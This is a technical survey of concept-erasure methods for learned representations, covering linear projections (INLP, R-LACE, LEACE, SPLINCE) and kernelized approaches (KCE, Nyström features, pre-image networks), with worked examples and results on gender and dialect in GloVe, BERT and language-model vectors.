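# Kernelized and rate-distortion methods for erasing concepts from learned representations

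## What it means to erase a concept from a representation

Concept erasure changes the vectors that a trained machine-learning model produces so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute, such as gender or race, from them, while preserving their other content. People use it to keep a sensitive attribute out of decisions such as hiring or lending. They also use it to test whether a network relies on a property, by removing the property from the network's internal vectors and checking whether the output changes. The early methods are linear projections, and the best of them provably prevent any linear classifier from predicting the attribute. Most modern classifiers are nonlinear, however, and a second group of methods aims to protect against those. Some of these methods raise a coding rate, roughly the number of bits needed to store the vectors that share a label. Others push HSIC, a kernel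 measure of dependence, towards zero.

### Gender in word vectors

A representation is the vector that a trained model assigns to an input, such as a word, a text or an image. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, gives each word 300 numbers, and the language model BERT gives each text 768. Properties such as gender, tense and formality are spread across many of these numbers. In practice, researchers find out what a vector contains by training another model to predict such properties from it.

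A probe is a classifier (or a regressor, if the attribute is a number) that takes the vectors as input and predicts the attribute, which is the concept C. Gender in word vectors is the standard test case, and *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) built the version that several later papers reuse. It took the 150,000 most common GloVe words and measured how far each one points along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The 7,500 words furthest towards "he" became the male-biased class, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" the female-biased class, and another 7,500 with almost no component in that direction the neutral class. A linear probe told the two genders apart with 100% accuracy, which is not very surprising because the labels came from a linear measurement of the same vectors. The paper also found that gender was spread over dozens to hundreds of orthogonal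 directions.

Deleting gendered words from the input can reduce a classifier's gender bias without eliminating it. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) removed first names and pronouns from online biographies, then trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. The gaps between women and men in how often the classifiers got the occupation right shrank, but significant gaps remained, and they still tracked the existing gender imbalance of each occupation. Models also pick up attributes they weren't trained to predict. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, using data balanced so that race didn't help with the task. A probe on the network's inner vectors still recovered the race label 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

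### Two demands, and why one alone is trivial

An erasure function maps the original representation X to an erased representation Z. It has to prevent anyone from predicting the concept C from Z, while keeping as much as possible of everything else in X.

The first demand is easy to meet on its own. If every word is mapped to the zero vector, a probe gets the same input for "king" and "queen" and can do no better than always predict the more common class. Replacing each vector with random numbers works equally well, but in both cases the result is useless. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) compares random vectors with real erasure methods. Random vectors reduced the gender probe's accuracy on GloVe to 50.2%, lower than any of those methods did. On a set of tweets, they also reduced sentiment accuracy from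 75.5% to 50.8%, which is roughly chance. A measure of how well a method hides C therefore means very little without a measure of what the method keeps.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) models X as a function of C and a hidden variable U that holds everything else. In this model, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are compatible if and only if U and C are independent. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, for example, profession carries some information about gender, so an erasure function must either leave some of the information about gender or remove some of the information about profession.

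### Guardedness: which probes fail

*Null It Out* defines the first demand precisely. A set of vectors is guarded with respect to a class of probes if no probe in that class predicts C better than always guessing the majority label. Linear guardedness covers only linear probes, while nonlinear guardedness covers all probes.

A later paper restates the idea in terms of information. The entropy of C, $H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, is the average uncertainty about C before anyone has looked at a vector. The mutual information $I(Z;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid Z)$ is the amount by which knowing Z reduces that uncertainty. Mutual information assumes an ideal observer, so for a restricted class $\mathcal{V}$ of probes Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a weaker quantity due to earlier work, the $\mathcal{V}$-information:

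$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z)$ is the lowest average log-loss that any probe in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when predicting C from Z, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the lowest that any of them can reach without seeing Z. An erasure function guards C up to $\varepsilon$ if the difference between these two losses is below $\varepsilon$.

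A nonlinear probe can recover a concept perfectly from vectors that are linearly guarded. Suppose the vectors form four tight clusters of equal size, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Let C be "female" for the first two clusters and "male" for the last two. Both classes then have their mean at the origin. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a two-valued concept, linear guardedness holds exactly when the class means are equal, so these vectors are linearly guarded. Yet a probe that multiplies the two coordinates recovers C without error, since the product is positive for every "female" vector and negative for every "male" one.

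The equal-means condition concerns a linear probe's training loss, not its accuracy. A line that separates only the cluster at (1, 1) from the rest classifies three of the four clusters correctly, which gives 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the majority class. So the accuracy and information definitions can disagree on the same vectors, though papers tend to use the same word for both.

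If Z is statistically independent of C, then $p(c \mid z) = p(c)$ for every z, so no probe, whatever its architecture, can do better than guessing the majority label. Anything computed from Z is also independent of C, by the data-processing inequality. That inequality holds for mutual information but not in general for $\mathcal{V}$-information. In the four-cluster example, for instance, an ordinary four-class linear classifier could predict the quadrant, which reveals C. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that such a leak is possible with several output classes, and that it cannot happen with two under a simplified family of classifiers.

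Erasure methods estimate their statistics from a finite sample, and guardedness on that sample does not guarantee guardedness on new data. Guardedness over a whole population also does not guarantee it within each subgroup. Even if Z and C are fully independent across a dataset, gender may still be predictable from the representations of the nurses alone.

Independence is hard to confirm by experiment, because one probe's failure doesn't show that another will fail. On the GloVe words, *Null It Out* reports that erasure by linear projection reduced a linear probe's accuracy in predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same erased vectors reached 85.0%. A second probe can succeed without being more powerful than the first. Elazar and Goldberg trained a text encoder jointly with an adversary, a probe that the encoder learned to defeat. After 50 epochs the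 adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. But the encoder had learned to defeat only that adversary. A new probe with exactly the same architecture, trained on the finished vectors, reached 56.0%, or 59.7% on tweets not used in training.

### Measuring leakage and utility

A probe that recovers C from Z shows that information remains, but a failed probe doesn't show that it is gone, because a better probe might still find it. Measured leakage, meaning how well a probe recovers C from Z, is therefore a lower bound. For this reason, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train several nonlinear probes and report the highest accuracy among them. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the labels belong to one class, a probe with 70% accuracy does no better than always guessing that class,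 whereas 70% on balanced labels is a substantial leak. For a numerical concept, the usual measure is the probe's mean squared error, and a higher error means better erasure.

Utility is what Z still tells about X, or about a task label Y that someone wants to predict. Where a task exists, researchers train a classifier on Z and report its accuracy. Where none exists, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compare neighbourhoods:

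$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\mathrm{knn}(x) \cap \mathrm{knn}(z)|}{k}\right].$$

One measure of what survives erasure is the average share of a vector's k nearest neighbours that it keeps. In a dataset of n items, random vectors score k/n on average. The paper sets k to half of n, so random vectors would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.65 is only 0.15 above chance. Other measures are the error in reconstructing the original vectors X from the erased vectors Z, and the mutual information I(X;Z), which is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of coordinates.

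Simai and colleagues combine both demands into one ideal, which is the function Z of X with the largest I(X;Z) among all those independent of C. They use "perfect nonlinear guardedness" to mean this optimum, not just the absence of leakage.

### Kernels: linear methods in a larger space

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it fails in the four-cluster example, where C depends on a product of coordinates. It succeeds if that product is added as an extra coordinate. Kernel methods systematically supply such coordinates without computing them explicitly.

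A kernel $\kappa(x, x')$ is a similarity function that equals an inner product $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x')$ in some feature space, where $\Phi$ is the map that produces the features. Take the degree-2 polynomial kernel on vectors with two coordinates:

$$(x^\top x' + 1)^2 = 1 + 2x_1x_1' + 2x_2x_2' + x_1^2x_1'^2 + x_2^2x_2'^2 + 2x_1x_2x_1'x_2'.$$

The right-hand side is the inner product of two vectors with six features each,

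$$\Phi(x) = \left(1,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2\right).$$

The last feature is the product that reveals C. A probe that is linear in these six features therefore separates the four clusters perfectly, although its boundary is curved in the original plane. For a GloVe vector with 300 coordinates, the same kernel corresponds to 45,451 features, but computing it still takes one inner product of length 300, one addition and one squaring.

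Algorithms that use the data only through inner products can work from the Gram matrix K instead of the features. Its entry $K_{ij} = \kappa(x_i, x_j)$ is the similarity of items i and j. For the four cluster centres, K has 9 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Kernel methods often rely on approximations because this matrix can be very large. For the 15,000 male- and female-biased GloVe words, it has 225 million entries.

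Each kernel $\kappa$ has its own reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of functions of the form $f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i\,\kappa(x_i, x)$ and their limits. The space is called "reproducing" because the value $f(x)$ is the inner product of $f$ and the function $\kappa(x, \cdot)$. A function in the RKHS is thus a linear probe on the kernel's features, and its norm limits how sharply it can vary from one input to the next.

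The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\kappa(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x - x'\rVert^2)$. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and $\gamma$ controls how fast. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Unlike the polynomial kernel, it is also characteristic, which means that its RKHS is rich enough to detect every kind of statistical dependence in the limit of unlimited data. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) add in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that changing the kernel, or even a setting such as $\gamma$, changes the implicit features, so removing C from one feature space may not remove it from another.

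### What a method may change, and which labels it sees

Post-hoc erasure keeps the model that produced the vectors frozen and learns only the function from X to Z. This suits people who lack the computing power to retrain a large model or can access it only through a paid interface. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, erase concepts from GPT-3.5 vectors this way. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights. Akbari and colleagues combine the two by first fine-tuning BERT on the task and then applying post-hoc erasure to the resulting vectors.

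Supervised erasure uses the task labels Y, so it can preserve the information the task needs and discard other content. Unsupervised erasure doesn't use Y and has to preserve X in general, though it still needs labels for C, as supervised erasure does. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) calls supervised erasure "constrained" debiasing and unsupervised erasure "unconstrained" debiasing. Its method is post-hoc in the unsupervised case but fine-tunes BERT in the supervised one, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of using Y.

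### The datasets that recur

Besides the gendered GloVe words, three datasets appear often. De-Arteaga and colleagues built one of them, Bias in Bios, from web pages. It contains 397,340 English biographies across 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The task is to predict the occupation, and the concept is binary gender, taken from pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this binary as a simplification that erases people who do not fit it.

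The tweets in DIAL come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which matched 59.2 million geolocated tweets with census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from and fitted a model that links wording to demographics. Elazar and Goldberg used this corpus for two tasks, predicting sentiment, with the answer taken from emojis that they then deleted, and predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, with the mention removed. The "race" label is estimated from location and dialect rather than reported by the users, so a method that erases "race" from DIAL mostly erases dialect. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all of its speakers are African-American.

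Jigsaw is a dataset of online comments used to predict toxicity. Its concepts are vectors of scores rather than classes, with six scores for the religions a comment refers to and eight for gender and sexual orientation. The probe is therefore a regressor, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report its error separately for each score.

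## Linear projection: a full guarantee against linear probes

A linear erasure function multiplies each representation by a matrix P that sends certain directions to zero, so vectors that differ only along them become identical. These directions form the null space of P. P is a projection if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The main linear methods are all projections, but they differ in which directions they remove and how they treat the rest of the vector.

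A small dataset shows most of the differences. Let the first coordinate $x_1$ and the concept C each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the second coordinate be $x_2 = x_1 + C$. The four equally common vectors are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), where C is +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2), where C is −1. The first coordinate alone holds no information about C, but $x_2 - x_1$ equals C. The dataset comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to compare two projections.

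### INLP: remove what the classifier used, then repeat

Early work chose the directions by hand, for instance the difference between "he" and "she". Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, learns them from labelled data. It trains a linear classifier with weight vector w to predict C, then projects every representation onto the subspace perpendicular to w:

$$P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}.$$

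Because $w^\top Px = 0$ for every x, that classifier now gives all inputs the same score. A new classifier can often still predict C from another direction, so INLP trains one on the projected vectors, removes its direction, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class. For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension.

Learned directions work much better than hand-picked ones. After ten rounds on the GloVe words, a linear probe predicted gender with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removing ten differences between pairs such as "woman" and "man". The method loses more useful information on BERT vectors. For the biographies in Bias in Bios, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on vectors of 768 numbers, and accuracy in predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier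 recognised their true occupation fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

INLP removes all the information in the small dataset. The best linear classifier has weights (−1, 1), since $x_2 - x_1 = C$. Projecting out that direction sets both coordinates to $x_1 + C/2$, and a linear probe can still classify three of the four vectors correctly. The second round removes the only remaining direction, which maps every vector to zero. Deleting $x_2$ instead would have removed C completely and kept $x_1$.

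The direction a good classifier uses generally differs from the direction between the class means. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that INLP can therefore remove more dimensions than necessary in linear regression.

### R-LACE: a game between a projection and a classifier

Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE), the method of that second paper, fixes the number k of dimensions to remove and searches for the best projection directly. It sets up a minimax game:

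$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\left(c_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\right).$$

Here $x_n$ and $c_n$ are the n-th representation and its label, $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove k dimensions. One player adjusts the classifier's weights θ to lower the loss, while the other adjusts P to raise it.

The set $\mathcal{P}_k$ is awkward to search, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In the plane, for example, averaging the projections onto the two axes gives $\tfrac{1}{2}I$, which halves every vector and erases nothing. R-LACE therefore enlarges $\mathcal{P}_k$ to include all such averages. The result is a convex set called the Fantope. For vectors with d coordinates it is

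$$\mathcal{F}_k = \{A = A^\top :\ 0 \preceq A \preceq I,\ \operatorname{tr}(A) = d - k\},$$

that is, the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d − k. A true projection has only zeros and ones as eigenvalues.

The algorithm alternates between gradient steps on θ and P, and after each step on P it moves P to the nearest point of the Fantope. The final matrix may not be a projection (it could be something like $\tfrac{1}{2}I$), so the algorithm rounds it to a projection by keeping the d − k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

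These alternating steps are not guaranteed to converge, and in the experiments they did not converge smoothly. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeatedly froze P and trained a new classifier to convergence, stopping once its accuracy on held-out data fell to the majority rate. So R-LACE's protection against linear probes is tested rather than proven, though the test results were good. The figures below are for BERT vectors of the biographies, which the researchers first compressed to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the majority gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

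| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

On the GloVe words, too, R-LACE needed to remove only one direction, while INLP had not reached the majority rate after removing 20. *Null It Out* had concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Many directions carry some linear signal about gender, but removing the right one can eliminate that signal from all of them. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* later applied the same minimax game in a kernel's feature space.

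### LEACE: equal class means

LEAst-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE) replaces the search with a formula. It rests on a theorem about which vectors are linearly guarded. Suppose C is a category, written as a vector with a 1 for the item's class and 0 elsewhere, and every class has positive probability. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of C from Z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
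- Every class has the same mean vector: $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C = c] = \mathbb{E}[Z]$ for all c.
- Every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with every coordinate of C.

If all classes have the same mean vector, no linear predictor of the class can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant prediction. A linear predictor's score for a class mean is its average score over the class, and by Jensen's inequality, a convex loss at the average score is no higher than the average loss. Replacing each vector with its class mean therefore never increases the predictor's loss. When the class means are equal, this replacement gives every item the same vector, so the predictor's output is constant.

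For the other direction, suppose that a constant prediction minimises the cross-entropy loss. The best constant gives each class its overall probability $p_c$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class c is then

$$p_c\left(\mathbb{E}[Z] - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid C = c]\right).$$

This gradient is zero at a minimum, so the means must be equal. The covariance between Z and the indicator of class c is the same expression with the opposite sign, so it is also zero, which proves the third statement.

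Let $\Sigma_{XC}$ be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and those of C. If $Z = PX + b$, the covariance between Z and C is $P\Sigma_{XC}$, so by the theorem P guards C exactly when $P\Sigma_{XC} = 0$. Erasing a concept with m classes therefore requires removing at most m − 1 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear probe still predicted the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

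Many projections meet this condition. LEACE picks the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between X and Z:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XC}}\,W\,(x - \mu).$$

In this formula:

- μ is the mean of X.
- $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of X, and the superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists.
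- $P_{W\Sigma_{XC}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XC}$, the directions that correlate with C after whitening.
- $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening.

LEACE whitens the vector, isolates the part that correlates with C, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. The same map is optimal for every squared distance defined by an inner product.

For a two-valued concept and an invertible $\Sigma_{XX}$, the formula simplifies. Write σ for the covariance of X with C and $w = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\sigma$ for the weights of the least-squares predictor of C. Then

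$$r(x) = x - \frac{w^\top(x - \mu)}{w^\top\sigma}\,\sigma.$$

LEACE uses w to decide how much to subtract and σ as the direction in which to subtract it. INLP uses its classifier's weights for both. Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), an earlier linear method, uses σ for both, which makes it an orthogonal projection that also guarantees linear guardedness. In the small dataset, σ = (0, 1) and w = (−1, 1). SAL deletes the second coordinate and returns $(x_1, 0)$, while LEACE subtracts C from the second coordinate and returns $(x_1, x_1)$. Neither output contains any trace of C, but the average squared distance from the original is 2 for SAL and 1 for LEACE.

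On BERT vectors of the biographies, LEACE reduced a linear gender probe to chance accuracy and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. Linear guardedness makes a linear classifier's average scores equal for the two genders, but its error rates can still differ.

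Some difference between the class means remains on vectors outside the fitting data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that, for a strong concept signal, the squared size of this difference after whitening is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of fitting examples, so doubling the data roughly halves it. Testing a linear probe on the fitting data is uninformative because a fully trained probe scores at chance there by construction.

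### Four points that LEACE leaves alone

In the four-cluster example from the introduction, class 0 is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 1 is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two classes already have equal means, so $\Sigma_{XC} = 0$. The projection $P_{W\Sigma_{XC}}$ is then zero, and LEACE's formula reduces to r(x) = x, which leaves the data unchanged. The product of the coordinates still reveals the class.

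A linear map could have erased the class here. Deleting the second coordinate leaves both classes at 1 and −1 in equal proportions, so no probe could separate them. Projecting onto the diagonal through (1, 1) would instead leave class 1 at zero and class 0 away from it, so the classes would still be separable. Covariance with the class is zero before and after both projections, so it fails as a criterion for choosing between them.

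Real word vectors show the same weakness. After R-LACE removed one direction from the GloVe word vectors, a small neural network and a Gaussian-kernel classifier both predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. After INLP's 35 rounds, a neural network reached 85.0%, while a Gaussian-kernel classifier did no better than chance. Each paper trained its own probes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that INLP's collateral damage includes some of the nonlinear signal. A more precise linear edit probably leaves more of that signal in place.

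### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE doesn't use the task label Y. If Y and C are correlated, the direction that LEACE removes may also carry much of what a classifier needs for the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint to LEACE's problem. Among all matrices P that satisfy

$$P\Sigma_{XC} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY},$$

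their method, SPLINCE, chooses the one that changes the vectors least. The first constraint gives linear guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance between the representation and Y exactly as it was. For centred data, the solution is

$$P = W^{+}V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top W.$$

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the whitened directions that do not correlate with C. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the whitened task directions $W\Sigma_{XY}$ and every direction perpendicular to both the task and concept directions.

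A solution exists only if the whitened concept directions and the whitened task directions share only the zero vector. When C and Y are both binary, this means their covariances with X must not be parallel. The theorem also assumes both covariances are nonzero.

In the small dataset, let Y equal $x_1$ or C, chosen at random with equal probability. The covariance of X with Y is then (½, 1). LEACE outputs $(x_1, x_1)$, which reduces the covariance to (½, ½). SPLINCE outputs $(x_1, 2x_1)$, which keeps it at (½, 1), but its average squared distance from X is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. Both outputs contain the same information, $x_1$.

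Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that any two projections with the same null space lead to the same predictions from a linear model trained afterwards without regularisation, provided its loss has a unique minimum. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the later model is frozen or its training penalises large weights.

The experiments are consistent with this account. One used Bias in Bios to test whether a classifier could tell professors from other people, with training data that matched occupation to gender 90% of the time. SPLINCE kept all of the squared covariance with the task by design, while LEACE kept 7% and SAL 0.1%. As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL on a test set without the correlation, including on the combination of occupation and gender with the worst performance. With all 28 occupations and their natural gender balance,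 the advantage disappeared. A frozen classifier scored 81.11% after SPLINCE and 81.07% after LEACE, and after retraining the methods were statistically indistinguishable.

For language models, the researchers took prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured how the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word depended on two scores for each profession, one for stereotype and one for factual gender, meaning gender by definition, as with "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, where 1 would mean no effect. For the factual score, the multiplier was 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE amplified the model's use of factual gender in this case, so an unchanged covariance doesn't imply unchanged behaviour. On Winobias, a test of which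 profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other projections in two of three Llama models, but accuracy dropped as the researchers applied SPLINCE to more layers.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if a two-valued Y and a two-valued C are associated, a linearly guarded representation that still separates the task classes on average must leak C within at least one of those classes. Among the items with Y = +1 in the small dataset, those with C = −1 all have $x_1 = 1$, because their Y must have come from $x_1$, while a third of those with C = +1 have $x_1 = -1$. So $x_1$ carries some information about C within this class, even though the two are independent in the full dataset.

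The same paper proposes TC-LEACE, which equalises the means of the concept classes within each task class but does not guarantee linear guardedness over the whole dataset. On chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and a chest tube as the concept, it restored most of the task performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE.

### What a linear map offers in return

The guarantee covers only linear probes, but obtaining it takes little computation. LEACE needs only the mean of X and two covariance matrices, which a program can accumulate in one pass without storing the vectors. It has no learning rate to tune and no stopping rule.

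Its output also stays in the original space and close to the original vectors, so the remaining layers of a frozen network can process it directly. Belrose and colleagues used this to erase parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's eraser after applying the earlier ones. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Both methods remove the same linear information about C, so an experimenter using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

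Edits that are small on average can still include some large ones. The LEACE map for the small dataset lengthens (1, 0) to (1, 1), which an orthogonal projection could never do. In some language models this growth compounded until the network produced invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE's matrix with SAL's just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The blend's output is still linearly guarded, because both matrices send $\Sigma_{XC}$ to zero.

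They conjecture that no tractable method can give a comparable guarantee against all nonlinear probes without damaging the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation could hold C in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

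## Kernelized Concept Erasure and kSAL: linear erasure in a kernel feature space

Many nonlinear probes are linear in a kernel's features, so a simple way to erase a concept nonlinearly is to map X into that feature space and run a linear erasure method there. Kernelized Concept Erasure (KCE) does this with the R-LACE game, and kSAL does it with Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL). Both can prevent linear probes in the chosen feature space from recovering the concept, but they give little protection against other nonlinear probes.

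The four clusters that LEACE left unchanged show why the idea is attractive. The kernel $\kappa(x, x') = (x^\top x')^2$ has three features:

$$\Phi(x) = \left(x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2\right).$$

Class 0, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), has the features $(1, \sqrt{2}, 1)$. Class 1, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), has $(1, -\sqrt{2}, 1)$. Setting the middle feature to zero maps all four points to (1, 0, 1), so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. The kernel had already merged the two points within each class, because x and −x have the same squares and products. In this example, the erased features therefore retain no other information that distinguishes the points.

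### The game in the RKHS

The classifier and the projection in R-LACE use the representations only through inner products, so Ravfogel and colleagues could replace each x with Φ(x). KCE removes a single direction w from the RKHS with the same projection formula as INLP, written $P_w^{\perp}$ here. The probe's weights θ belong to the same space:

$$\max_{w}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\left(c_n,\ \langle \theta,\ P_w^{\perp}\Phi(x_n)\rangle\right).$$

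With a Gaussian kernel, w and θ have infinitely many coordinates, so a computer cannot store them directly. KCE relies on a representer lemma, which lets both be weighted sums of the training examples' features:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\Phi(x_i), \qquad \theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i\Phi(x_i).$$

This restriction costs neither player anything. Suppose w points partly outside the span of the training features. Projecting it out then still maps different vectors in the span to different places, so a linear probe can recover everything it could before. The eraser should therefore choose a w inside the span. Once it does, any part of θ perpendicular to the span adds zero to every training score. (Classical representer theorems also include a penalty on large weights. KCE has no such penalty, and its lemma is a weaker one about local optima.)

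The players now choose N numbers each. Write k(x) for the vector of similarities $\kappa(x_i, x)$ between x and the training examples, and K for the Gram matrix. The probe's score after erasure is

$$\langle \theta, P_w^{\perp}\Phi(x)\rangle = \beta^\top k(x) - \frac{(\beta^\top K\alpha)\,(\alpha^\top k(x))}{\alpha^\top K\alpha}.$$

The first term is the probe's score before erasure, and the second subtracts the contribution of the direction w. Every quantity in the formula is a kernel value, so evaluating it doesn't require computing Φ.

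Ravfogel and colleagues say that evaluating this objective takes $O(N^4)$ operations, because they write the product in the numerator as a quadratic form with a separate N × N matrix for each pair of training examples. That would be about $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations for the 7,350 words in their training set, and they consider the method infeasible beyond a few hundred examples. But the factored form above needs only about $N^2$ operations, so the fourth power comes from how they write the formula. They are right about the other difficulty, which is that the objective contains a ratio of two quadratic functions of α, so it isn't concave in α and gradient steps can settle on a poor direction.

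### The Nyström approximation

Explicit feature vectors for the training examples would turn the problem back into R-LACE. The rows of $U\Lambda^{1/2}$, from the eigendecomposition $K = U\Lambda U^\top$ of the Gram matrix, are such vectors, because their inner products are exactly the entries of $K$. The decomposition takes about $N^3$ operations and produces $N$ features per example.

The Nyström method reduces both numbers by approximating K with a matrix of lower rank L, built from L landmark examples. Ravfogel and colleagues use L = 1,024. Setting up the features then takes about $L^3 + L^2N$ operations, or roughly nine billion for the 7,350 words, and each optimisation step takes about $L^2$. A Gaussian kernel's Gram matrix has full rank whenever the examples are distinct, so the 1,024 features can only approximate it.

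With $\tilde\Phi(x)$ for the approximate features, the game becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{F}_1}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\left(c_n,\ \theta^\top P\,\tilde\Phi(x_n)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_1$ is the Fantope from R-LACE for removing one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this version as convex-concave. It's true that the loss is convex in θ and that P ranges over a convex set. But the score is linear in P, so a convex loss such as cross-entropy is convex in P too, whereas the maximising player would need it to be concave. Nothing therefore guarantees that the alternating steps find the best projection.

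The researchers ran 35,000 batches for each kernel and kept the projection that most reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the evaluation set. A linear probe trained on the projected features then predicted gender with 50.59% accuracy, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the majority class.

### From the features back to a vector

The result so far is a set of 1,024 numbers per word. Many uses, such as comparing words or feeding a model that expects 300 coordinates, need a vector in the original space. This requires finding a pre-image, a vector whose kernel features match those left after erasure.

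An exact pre-image may not exist. In the four-cluster example, a pre-image of (1, 0, 1) would need $x_1^2 = 1$, $x_2^2 = 1$ and $x_1x_2 = 0$, and no real vector meets all three conditions. Φ maps the plane onto a curved surface in the feature space, and projection moves points off that surface.

KCE therefore trains a neural network f to approximate pre-images. It takes the original vector x and returns an erased vector z = f(x) with the same number of coordinates. Training minimises

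$$\lVert P\tilde\Phi(x) - \tilde\Phi(f(x))\rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)\,\tilde\Phi(f(x))\rVert^2.$$

The first term brings the output's features close to the erased features. The second penalises any component of the output's features along the erased direction.

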